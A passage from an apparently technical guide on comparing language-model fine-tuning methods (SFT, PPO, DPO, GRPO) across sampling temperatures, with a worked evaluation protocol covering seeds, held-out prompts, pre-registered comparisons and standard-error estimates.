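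This grid shows that the dialogue result is less secure, which an average would have hidden. But both models always ran at the same temperature, so the grid can't show whether GOPO at its best temperature beats GRPO at its best. Researchers can test this by comparing each model with a fixed set of reference responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did with human-written summaries.

### A worked protocol

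Suppose a team wants to compare SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO on problems with checkable answers. It has the budget for three training seeds per method, five temperatures, 500 prompts and 16 samples per prompt. That is 4 × 3 × 5 × 500 × 16, or 480,000 outputs at most. If one temperature is zero and the team decodes greedily only once per prompt, the total falls to 390,000.

1. Train three SFT checkpoints with different seeds, then start one PPO, one DPO and one GRPO run from each. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, using prompts that are not among the 500.
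2. Fix everything in the evaluation except temperature: the inference program, number format, chat template, answer checker and output limit. Set the limit at least as high as the longest one used in training. Turn off top-k and top-p, so that their order relative to temperature doesn't matter.
3. Choose the temperatures in advance, for example 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1.3. Include the temperature at which PPO and GRPO sampled during training.
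4. Set aside 100 of the 500 prompts at random for tuning. Use them to pick one temperature for each method, based on its average over the three seeds.
5. Before looking at the other 400 prompts, write down the main comparison, such as GRPO against SFT with each at its chosen temperature. Name a common temperature for a second comparison.
6. On those 400 prompts, report every method at every temperature, with each seed shown separately. Include the average entropy, the average length and the share of answers cut off by the limit.

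Picking one temperature per method, instead of one per checkpoint, keeps the search small and suits a claim about methods. With only 100 tuning prompts, the team will sometimes miss the best temperature, but the score it reports will still be right on average for the temperature it chose.

The results then cover all five rules. The team can read the common-temperature and tuned comparisons directly from them, and a product team can look up the temperature nearest its own. The team can also use the entropy figures to roughly match two methods on entropy, by finding the temperatures at which their outputs were about equally random.

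If accuracy is near 50% and the other assumptions from the section on noise hold, the difference between two methods at one temperature has a standard error of about 1.2 points from prompts and sampling. If results also vary by a point between training seeds, the total standard error is 1.4 points. The 95% margin is then about 2.8 points, which is roughly the smallest gap this design can detect.

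Four methods form six pairs, so comparing every pair at five temperatures makes 30 comparisons. Even if all the methods were equally good, one or two of these comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. The team should therefore name its main comparison in advance and treat the rest as descriptive.

If two curves cross, the team first has to check that the crossing is real. Suppose DPO leads GRPO by 4 points at T = 0.3 and trails it by 5 at T = 1. Both gaps exceed the margin, so if all three seeds show the same pattern, the team can conclude that DPO is better at low temperatures and GRPO at high ones. If DPO leads by only 1 point at T = 0.3, the evidence still supports GRPO's lead at T = 1 but shows no clear difference at T = 0.3.

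The team can still make a useful recommendation if the ranking really does change with temperature. If DPO's tuned score is also clearly higher on the 400 prompts, DPO is the better choice for someone who can set the temperature, and GRPO is the better choice for someone whose system must run at T = 1. The team shouldn't average the two results to pick an overall winner.

A smaller version uses two temperatures fixed in advance, such as 0.6 and 1, with four samples per prompt, and takes 48,000 outputs, a tenth of the original maximum. The standard error from prompts and sampling is still about 1.2 points, because the team has no temperature to tune and can report on all 500 prompts. However, the team can't compare the methods at tuned temperatures, see the shape of the temperature curve or measure pass@k beyond k = 4.

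The team should keep all three training seeds, even though using one would save another two-thirds of the outputs, because it can't tell from a single run whether a result comes from the method or from luck in training. If the same method leads clearly at both temperatures, the team can stop testing and limit its claim to those two temperatures. If the leader changes, testing only the two methods involved at one more temperature requires 12,000 outputs.
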